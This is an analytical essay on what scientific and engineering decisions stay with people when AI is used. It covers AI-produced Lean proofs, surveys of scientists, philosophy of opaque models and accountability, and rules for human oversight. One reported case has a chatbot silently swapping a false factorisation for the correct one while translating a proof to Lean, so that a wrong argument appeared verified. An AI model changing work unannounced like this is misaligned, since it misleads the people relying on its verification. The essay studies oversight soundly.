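Even when someone has checked that a formal statement matches the theorem, the written proof can still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false argument for a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted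 the proof. A reader who saw only that the Lean proof had passed would have thought the original argument was sound.

The same paper found such mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one step, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version needs five, because the two use different methods. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, but they do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen considers the Lean code a genuine solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). The theorem is therefore settled, but a mathematician who wants to use a step from the written proof should check it first.

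Experts also have to judge whether a proved statement answers the question people were asking. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of a prize problem in mathematical physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official problem description specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that the Lean code establishes. This objection is about the wording of the prize problem, so a proof checker cannot resolve it.

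The proof of the Riemann hypothesis the following month shows how well the division of work can go. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library had run several independent checkers on the code and certified both the statement and the proof. The code relied directly only on the standard library, so the people who checked the statement did not first have to examine thousands of new definitions.

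Mathematicians have to do all the checking for the manuscripts without Lean code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first. That would have spared experts some work, since they can concentrate on whether a theorem matters once they know it is true.

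### Which errors reach the record

Cases like these cannot show how often computed results mislead people, because engineers write papers about the platform that sank but few about analyses that a hand calculation confirmed. OpenAI's release has the opposite gap, because it leaves out the model's failures. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), and Sutherland has asked the company to publish the ones it failed to solve as well.

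Case reports also include only the errors that a second source exposed. Farman had his own instruments, and the pneumonia researchers happened to train a readable model on the same data as the neural network. Without a second source, a wrong result can go undetected for years and never be reported.

Mistakes that people make without a computer are seldom investigated. If an astronomer in 1985 mistook an exploding star for a scratch on a photographic plate, probably nobody ever knew. An engineer who catches a colleague's arithmetic error corrects it without writing a report. The limits of human checking do occasionally become public. Referees at a leading journal spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify all of it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that this led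 Hales to look for a way to have a computer check the proof.

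## What scientists keep in their own hands, and the arguments for it

Scientists sometimes want to make a decision themselves, even when a program could make it well. A chemist may analyse her own measurements because she wants to understand the reaction, or because she must defend the result. A more accurate program would remove a worry about errors, but it would not remove either of these reasons. Researchers can learn scientists' stated reasons from interviews and their actual behaviour from usage records.

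### Preferences stated in interviews

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that builds AI tools for research, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about AI agents and published the results in November 2026 as *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Many said they would gladly hand over time-consuming work such as administration, processing large data sets, writing code and documenting procedures, which would give them more time for fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. Ai2 sorted their conditions for trusting an agent into five dimensions.

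| Dimension | What the scientist needs |
|---|---|
| Validation | A way to verify the answer, for example against the original publications |
| Privacy | Assurance that the agent protects sensitive data and opens only the files it has permission to open |
| Objectivity | A way to recognise bias, such as a search that finds only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis |
| Accountability | Agreement on who verifies the result and stands behind it |
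| Transparency | A view of how the agent reached the answer, including the sources it left out |

Even an agent that never made a mistake could read confidential files or leave nobody able to explain a result. Some interviewees also worried about their own development. One early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students, a precaution that the coding trial described earlier partly supports. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the researcher has learned nothing.

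Researchers in an earlier interview study were more reluctant to automate data analysis, though they wanted practical benefits from automation, such as efficiency and safety. For *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research* (2025), David Douglas (not the philosopher Douglas who wrote about inductive risk) interviewed 18 researchers at a national science agency and analysed 16 of the interviews. The researchers worked in automation engineering, computational design, conservation, materials science and synthetic biology.

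How much the scientists cared about explanations depended on what the machine did. A laboratory robot carries out steps the researcher has already defined, and its actions are visible or recorded. A machine-learning model may reach its result through decisions the researcher can't see. This fits Bainbridge's advice that if people must check a computer's decisions, it should use methods they can follow.

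Douglas's interviews began in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the greater willingness of Ai2's group may reflect four years of improvement in AI systems. It may also reflect the difference between processing data and interpreting them. If so, scientists' preferences have changed less than they seem to have.

Scientists had the strongest reservations about using AI for hands-on work. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories or outdoors, in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. At least five of them used AI daily, so unfamiliarity can't be the main explanation for their reservations. They thought some experiments, such as surgery to implant sensors in a rodent's brain, were too risky for a system that makes mistakes. Chatbots are also awkward to consult in a clean room or a forest. Finally, the interviewees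 relied on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to handle a delicate fuel capsule by feel.

When asked to sketch an ideal assistant, the 12 participants favoured systems that stay in the background, for example by monitoring a task's status or organising a laboratory's knowledge. One participant did not want to lose the chance to "do the actual work" herself. More reliable models and better equipment would not resolve her objection, though they would resolve most of the others.

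The three studies cover 45 people in total, found largely through the researchers' own networks and recommendations. They are good evidence of the reasons scientists have, but they don't reliably show how many scientists share them.

### What the usage records show

A much larger study of behaviour, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million research messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to OpenAI's systems. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. A Chinese account of the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), reports 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication.

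The scientists did not reserve ideas for themselves. On its summary page, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, the company highlights that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The bar was low, since three messages on the subject were enough to count. Who supplied the question is more informative:

| Messages about research ideas | Share |
|---|---|
| The scientist had an idea and asked the model to refine it | 36% |
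| The scientist gave a specific question and asked for help with it | 35% |
| The scientist asked the model to propose research questions | 23% |
| Unclassified | 6% |

The scientist brought the question or the idea in about 71% of these messages. Liao and colleagues found that this varied with the stage of the work. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model what to investigate, while those developing a particular question usually supplied it themselves. An early suggestion can matter more than its share of messages implies, because it may determine all the questions that follow. The messages can't show how many of the model's suggestions ended up in a paper.

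On average, scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software, and within the same kind of task it was higher for requests that needed more scientific expertise. It leaves out checks that scientists make without messaging the model, such as opening the cited paper or running the code and looking at the graph. It also includes follow-ups unrelated to accuracy, such as a request for a shorter paragraph. The rate therefore measures continued involvement and is weak evidence of how well scientists catch errors.

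Survey answers suggest that checking AI output takes effort. In a survey of 251 participants, the most common difficulty was the time needed to check and correct output, named by 45.4%. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists for Google. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but also spending substantial time on verification.

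More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. This conflicts with the idea that scientists guard their judgement, because few scientific tasks depend more on expert judgement than evaluating a colleague's work. Reviewing is also slow and unpaid, and scientists may choose what to hand over for convenience more often than on principle.

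The three researchers who ran the OpenAI study all have ties to the company. The participants were enthusiasts who had applied for access to its models, and 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the categories by hand. The volunteers probably delegate more to AI than most scientists do, so it is more striking that they still supplied most of the questions.

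### Inside the companies that build the models

AI companies have the best access to strong models and the fewest reservations about using them, so the work their researchers still do themselves is a useful indication of where human experts are still needed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

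The two facts are compatible because writing code and deciding what it should do are different jobs. In April, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called that number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The 88% should also be read with caution, because "steering" could mean an hour of careful design or a single sentence of instruction. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how much human judgement went into the code, though it does show that about one change in eight needed no human help.

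OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Part of that rise could come from a different mix of work, since staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

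OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent GPT-6 models, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They also believed they chose promising directions better than the models did. One researcher agreed but was not at all confident that this would last. In the TasteVal comparison, a model chose experiments more efficiently than experts, which gives some reason to doubt that it will. But the TasteVal problems came with a goal and a score, and OpenAI's researchers also have to choose the goal.

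*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports another reason for keeping people involved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, wants to retain human oversight because of concerns about losing control as systems become more capable. This reason does not depend on people making better choices than the model, and it becomes stronger as the model improves.

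### Illusions of understanding

Some scientists want to keep doing the work because they think they would otherwise understand less. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett developed this worry into an argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). It has roughly five steps:

1. AI tools appeal to scientists because they promise to save effort and to overcome human limits such as bias. The promise covers every stage of research, from searching the literature and standing in for human participants to analysing data and reviewing papers.
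2. Tools that seem more capable and objective than people invite the sort of trust that scientists place in expert colleagues.
3. People who can draw on somebody else's knowledge tend to mistake it for their own. A scientist with a good predictive model may therefore believe she understands a phenomenon better than she does.
4. AI tools suit some questions and methods better than others. Scientists will drift towards those and may think they are exploring every worthwhile hypothesis. They may also take the tools for neutral, though the tools reflect the viewpoints of whoever produced the data and designed the software.
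5. Science could then produce more while understanding less, and the illusions would stop scientists from noticing.

The usage records support the first step, since participants most often explained their optimism by saying that AI completes research tasks faster. The film-question experiments described earlier support the third, since access to a model sharply raised people's confidence while lowering their accuracy. But those participants were members of the public answering trivia, and they didn't get the corrections that scientists get, such as a failed experiment or a referee's objection. A scientist who asks whether a correct result is enough, as one of Ai2's interviewees did, also knows that having an answer differs from understanding it.

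The argument is also conditional. Messeri and Crockett offered it as a warning about what happens if scientists trust the tools too readily. The prediction in the fourth step is the easiest to test.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

The broadest evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively and 22% less engagement between scientists.

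A scientist can therefore gain from a choice that slightly harms the field. But scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have preferred crowded topics with plenty of data. The study cannot fully separate that preference from the effect of the tools. Most of the papers it examined also predate language models, which are easier than earlier AI tools to use on topics without large data sets.

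Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a shift towards safer questions, but also more insights from other fields. Both can happen when a chemist borrows a method from physics to answer a question she already expected to be able to answer. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik fears that asking AI for ideas will concentrate research on popular topics, and UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* notes that OpenAI's researchers raised the same concern. In the OpenAI researchers' survey, 23% of the reasons participants gave for why AI would speed up discovery concerned finding more promising questions, and 14% concerned exploring a broader range.

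Any narrowing caused by AI also has to be compared with what scientists do without it. The chemists that Jia and colleagues studied kept returning to a few popular ingredients that worked no better than the rest. A model trained on reports of their experiments would probably repeat the habit, but a program that picked some experiments at random would break it. So the effect may depend less on whether scientists use AI than on whether the AI was trained on their past choices.

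Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another survey. OpenAI planned to give free subscriptions to the first 50,000 eligible scientists who applied from 23 November 2026. If it assigned the places by lottery instead, researchers could compare the topics that winners and losers went on to study, since both groups would have been equally keen to use AI.

### Opaque models and epistemic control

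According to Douglas, the philosopher Paul Humphreys had four concerns about automated science, all more basic than the choice of topics. The first three were that if people don't understand automated science, they may understand the world less, make more errors and find fewer applications. The fourth was that machines cannot reproduce the creativity that science needs. This last concern is now less convincing, since AI has proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

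The other three rest on an argument about opacity, which Ratti (2026) reconstructs in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. People design a neural network's structure, but the network builds its own internal representation of the data. To remain in charge, scientists must translate that representation into the concepts of their field. Often they can't, because the network spreads each feature over many nodes and each node helps represent many features. Some of what it represents may not correspond to any human concept. Humphreys concluded that such systems push people away from the centre of science.

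Ratti tests this conclusion with two conditions for epistemic control, both matters of degree. *Tracking* holds when scientists can show that a method responds to the standards of their discipline. *Tracing* holds when at least one scientist can explain, in terms the discipline accepts, how the method reached its outcome. A biologist who copies DNA with PCR, the standard laboratory technique, can do both, because each step has an accepted benchmark and she can explain how the steps led to the product.

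Suppose a neural network sorts tumours by their molecular features. Biologists who want to know how a cancer develops need a mechanism, meaning a set of identifiable parts and the causal relations between them. The network may use far too many features for anyone to turn its internal relations into a mechanism, so tracking fails. But if biologists want only to divide tumours into useful classes, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and tracking holds even though the network is just as opaque. Ratti concludes that opacity undermines control only for certain goals, and that Humphreys overstated the loss.

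Tracing is harder to defend, and Ratti says that a similar argument applies but does not work it out. Biologists can trace how they chose the data and tested the network, but not how the network classified a particular patient's tumour. They may need to know this when the classification conflicts with the laboratory results for that patient.

Ratti's second reply is that a machine-learning system includes much more than its internal representation, and people decide most of the rest. One of his examples is the F-measure, a score that combines *precision* (*P*, the share of flagged cases that are real) with *recall* (*R*, the share of real cases that the system flags):

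F = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

Somebody has to choose *β*, which sets how much recall counts compared with precision. With invented numbers, the choice decides which of two classifiers is better:

| | Precision | Recall | F with *β* = 0.5 | F with *β* = 1 | F with *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Classifier B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

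A hospital most concerned about missing cancers would choose a high *β* and get B. That choice gives the hospital control over what the system is for, but not over what it learns. The researchers who built the pneumonia models also chose their data and measures carefully, and the models still learned to treat asthma as protective.

Ratti also concedes to Humphreys that if a network can classify tumours but can't explain them, biologists who adopt it will tend to value classification and give less weight to explanation. Scientists set the standards, but the tool influences which ones it is practical for them to care about. This resembles Messeri and Crockett's fourth step, with a field's aims narrowing as well as its topics.

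### Trusting an instrument without understanding it

*Reliabilism* is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, whether or not the believer understands the process. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this view to computer simulations, arguing that scientists can trust an opaque simulation based on testing, robustness, past success and expert knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) pointed out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it did.

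Galileo had a similar problem with the telescope, since he had no full theory of how it formed images. He could point it at distant buildings and ships, go and check what he had seen, and then turn it to the sky. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has called this the Galilean strategy. On this view, scientists who insist on understanding a classifier demand more of it than they have of other instruments.

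The strategy works only if the instrument behaves the same way in the new setting. Ratti mentions networks that classify medical images by non-medical information. Suppose that 95% of the scans showing cancer come from a hospital whose scanner leaves a small mark in the corner, and that only 5% of the healthy scans have the mark. A network that uses only the mark will be right 95% of the time on scans from the same sources, no matter how many the researchers test. At a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark, it will classify every scan showing cancer as healthy.

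A reliabilist can fairly answer that the tests were too narrow and that a sensible team would have tried other hospitals. But this makes the view more demanding than it first appears, because the team has to guess what might matter and vary it in the tests. An expert who can see what the network looks at would notice the mark at once. Understanding the network is therefore a second way to find errors, and it is most valuable where nobody has thought of the right test.

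In research, there may be no suitable way to test whether a model is reliable. The Deutscher Wetterdienst could give its forecasters good reason to rely on AICON because AICON's forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. A model that proposes a new class of tumour has no such record for that class. Reliabilism also doesn't address one of the scientists' reasons for keeping decisions in their own hands, because even a perfectly reliable system would not give the chemist the understanding she wanted when she took up the problem.

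### Answering for a result

Accountability was one of Ai2's five dimensions, and Ai2 insists that delegating a task does not remove a scientist's responsibility for how the work gets done. A further argument for keeping decisions in human hands is that a person can answer for a result only if they can justify it and correct it if it is wrong. Someone who can't check the result can do neither, and the program can't answer for it either, so no one is accountable for the result.

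The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose work on autonomous weapons gave Ratti his two conditions, start from the same link between responsibility and control. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may neither influence the system nor understand it. Meyer's bank employee, for example, approves loans with no independent information, which gives the bank someone to blame but does not improve the decisions.

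The argument is compatible with ordinary collaboration, even when a scientist relies on work she could not repeat. An astronomer who signs a paper that depends on a colleague's analysis of a spectrum can answer for having relied on someone competent, and the colleague can answer for the analysis. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this by requiring only that some of the people involved meet the conditions. If a classifier does the analysis, someone behind it must be able to say why its output deserves belief, or nobody can answer for it. The ATLAS team meets this requirement because its members know how they set the discard limits and estimate what they lose by them.

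Scientists also have to be able to answer for a result without redoing the work. Participants in OpenAI's survey estimated that programming would take 2.83 times as long without AI, so a ten-hour job takes about three and a half hours with it. If a scientist then had to write the program again herself to be sure of it, the job would take about thirteen and a half hours. A check has to take less work than what it checks, as the hand calculation for the Sleipner wall would have. Nobody could read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but mathematicians can answer for the theorem because they checked its statement and several independent programs checked the proof.

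The argument from accountability therefore supports less than its defenders often want. It doesn't require a person to make every decision, but it does rule out delegating a decision that nobody has a practical way to test. It also affects whom an institution should name as responsible, which matters for the authorship rules and professional duties in the next section. An observatory that held the astronomer on duty responsible for candidates the software discarded before she saw them would be blaming her for a limit she can't change. The person who set the limit can answer for it, as long as that person sees the results of the random checks and has the authority to change the limit.

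## Rules that reserve decisions for people, and whether oversight works

Few laws require a person to make a particular scientific or engineering decision. More often, laws require that someone be able to intervene, or that a named person answer for the result. But an overseer who can intervene may miss the error, and the person who answers for the result may have had no way to check it.

### The EU AI Act

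Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes the overseer's job in some detail. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include programs that screen job applicants and some that keep machinery safe. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
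- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- bring the system to a safe halt.

Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the EU AI Act, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

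The only outputs that Article 14 requires people to confirm before anyone acts on them are remote identifications of a person, for example by their face. Two competent people must separately verify the match, though this rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

The text requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could install a stop button, train its staff about automation bias and arguably comply, even if the staff still approved nearly every wrong output.

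Most research decisions fall outside the Act. Article 2(6) (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. According to Recital 25 (on the AI Act Explorer), other AI systems remain covered when researchers use them, and a product of research must comply once it goes on the market. A tumour classifier that a university builds purely for a study is therefore exempt, but it must comply if a company later sells it to hospitals. An observatory's classifier would probably not count as high-risk even without the exemption.

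Engineers are more likely to be affected, though a recent amendment narrowed the rules for them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the term "safety component" to systems whose supplier intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model meant to stop a furnace overheating is a safety component, but one that recommends furnace settings to save fuel is not.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 does not yet bind anyone, so there is no record of whether it works.

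### Medicine manufacturing and drug decisions

A draft European rule for medicine factories, *Annex 22* to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, goes further by requiring companies to check the human as well as the model. European inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates. It covers machine-learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out large language models. A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory has to measure its human inspectors' performance before replacing them. If the model's confidence is very low, the factory should consider having it output "undecided", as in Chow's reject option.

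A factory may test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it must then monitor the operator's training and performance, as it would for any manual task, and keep records. In some cases the operator may have to check every output.

Monitoring the operator matters because a written procedure doesn't show how well she carries it out. Suppose a model catches 90% of defective vials and an inspector checks every vial it passes. If she catches 80% of the defective vials it missed, 20 in every 1,000 defective vials get through. If she has come to trust the model and catches only 30%, 70 get through. The procedure is the same in both cases, and only measuring her work would reveal the difference.

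Annex 22 is not yet in force. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a consultancy's guide updated in October, treats it as a consultation draft. Scilife, a software company, reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The ban on language models in critical uses may not survive, because the consultation suggested support for allowing them, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice for a workshop in the summer of 2026. The agency asked experts how much human oversight a factory would still need if it had automatic safeguards, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of oversight and safeguards to be enough.

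The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way to judge models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The proposal, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a draft without the force of law. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) describes its seven steps. A company states the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the *context of use*), and assesses the risk. It then plans tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

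Under the FDA's guidance, risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone determines which patients can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks the volume in each vial of an injected drug, and the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before release. A wrong volume could still harm a patient, but the second check lowers the risk to medium. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, so it doesn't restrict how chemists choose which molecules to make.

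Both frameworks require less proof about the model when there is a second safeguard. This is reasonable when the safeguard is independent of the model, as measuring the vials is. The experiments on anchoring suggest that a reviewer who sees the model's answer before forming her own is less independent, so a company that relies on such a reviewer should get a smaller reduction in testing.

The FDA sent a warning letter to a small homeopathic drug maker in Michigan that had left compliance to AI (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). According to the letter, the firm used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, and had never validated its manufacturing process. The owner replied that she had not known this was required because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA cited "overreliance" on AI and told the firm that, if it resumes production, an authorised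 person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output.

AI was not the firm's only problem. The inspectors also found insects in the building and drugs released without tests for microbes. But the case does show a limit of mandatory review, which is that a reviewer needs to know enough to notice what is missing. The owner didn't know about a step that the documents lacked, so reading them more carefully would not have helped her.

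### Levels of autonomy in aviation

Civil aviation has its own safety law, which will eventually include requirements equivalent to those in the AI Act. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. The levels below come from its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, with illustrative examples.

| Level | The system's role | The human's authority | Example |
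|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full | Highlights nearby aircraft on a display |
| 1B | Supports a choice | Full | Suggests airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks as directed | Full | Sets up an approach the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing a goal with the human | Partial | Replans the route with the pilot as the weather changes |
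| 3A | Decides and acts alone, but a human can override it | Limited, after an alert | Flies while a person on the ground monitors several aircraft |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no possibility of override | None | Lands the aircraft after the pilot loses consciousness |

EASA's detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications.

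The scale resembles Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels but specifies in more detail who can overrule whom. It also accounts for the danger an override can pose. At level 3B, the system takes over because no human is fit to, so the aircraft would crash if human approval were always required.

### Signing a design or a paper

In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal only work done under her *responsible charge*, which the model law for state licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision. A board can take away the licence of an engineer who seals plans she did not supervise. The American Society of Civil Engineers states in its 2024 policy on AI and engineering responsibility that AI can't be accountable or replace a professional engineer's judgement.

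In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who had used AI to help write a report and draw up plans for changes to a groundwater system. He checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory look, and they contained wrong dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. The board found that he had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans, though it did not consider the use of AI unethical in itself. He had also given the software confidential client information without permission.

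An engineer cannot easily exercise direct control over a program that produces a finished drawing in seconds. She can supervise a junior colleague by discussing choices as they come up, but with software she may see only the result. She can still set the design requirements herself, check the main forces by hand, as the designers of Sleipner A could have done, and refuse to sign if her results disagree with the program's.

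Scientists have no licence that can be revoked, so their rules depend on journals, employers and funders. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) propose that anyone who publishes work done by such agents should oversee the agent throughout the project, disclose what it contributed, and answer for the research after publication, which includes sharing data and correcting mistakes. Under *AI and authorship*, a set of publication norms from 2026, human authors alone are accountable, and they should verify every citation, statistic and line of code that AI helped to produce.

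If an agent does nearly all the work and no human has contributed enough to be an author, Resnik and colleagues would still not list the agent, because they think current systems have no moral understanding and can't bear responsibility. They would have people contribute more, preferably from the start, or at least by auditing the data or repeating an experiment. An audit or a repeat also tests the result, so it is less wasteful than work done only to put a name on the paper.

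Resnik and colleagues' most demanding proposal is to hold scientists morally responsible if they publish data that an agent invented. US federal rules already allow a finding of misconduct for reckless behaviour, and Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI output in research without reviewing it is reckless. They acknowledge that laboratory heads aren't usually held fully responsible for a student's fraud, but an agent, unlike a student, can't be punished. They also admit that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions would need guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness. A scientist who checked 50 of an agent's 5,000 data points might be judged negligent or reckless.

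### Staged handover in Utah

A regulator can also make human approval temporary. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

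The chance that these checks find a mistake depends on how often the system is wrong. If each prescription has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of finding at least one mistake among *n* prescriptions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes one prescription per patient, a reviewer who recognises every mistake, and a weekly sample of 20 (an invented figure).

| True error rate | Chance of finding a mistake in the first 100 | In all 500 | In one weekly sample of 20 |
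|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. But physicians who have approved dozens of correct prescriptions in a row may start to check less carefully. If they notice only half the mistakes, the limit after 500 prescriptions is about 1.2%.

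Rare kinds of patient are a bigger problem. Suppose the system fails with a skin condition that affects one patient in 100. The first 500 patients would include about five with the condition, and even if all five prescriptions were correct, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 45%. The programme could review more of these patients, but only if somebody had thought of the condition in advance.

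The weekly samples are better at detecting a sudden fault. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, two weekly samples of 20 would have an 87% chance of including at least one mistake. They would take far longer to reveal a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Acne creams suit this approach because most mistakes do limited harm and a doctor can change the treatment. From the 101st patient on, a wrong prescription may reach the patient before any physician sees it. The same schedule would be too dangerous for a drug that could kill with one dose. A laboratory could use the schedule for an agent that orders chemicals or sets instrument parameters, and add a rule that restores full approval after a serious mistake or a major update.

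### When oversight is only nominal

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do the oversight that most of the policies require. He argued that such policies also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He proposed that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

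In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its care for the environment. In robotics, a control loop is a circuit in which sensors send information to a person, whose instructions return to the machine. Someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives information, and usually isn't expected to act on it. A company can use the phrase in this second sense and let customers believe that a person is instructing the machine.

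The EU's data-protection law gives people special protections against decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so an organisation has a legal reason to add a person to the process, however little that person does. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is of that effect.

They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that, where the model outperformed the person, the two together did worse than the model alone, and infer that improving a model may make outcomes worse. This inference goes too far, because the finding compares the combination with the model alone. If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and the accuracy of the person using it rises from 78% to 88%, the combination falls further behind the model even though the person's decisions get better.

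The evidence in earlier sections only partly supports Green's main point. People often miss a system's mistakes, but the doctors reading spinal X-rays caught most of them. Oversight can work, and a regulator who requires it could reasonably ask for a measurement of how well it works in the workplace concerned.

### Supporting the people who supervise agents

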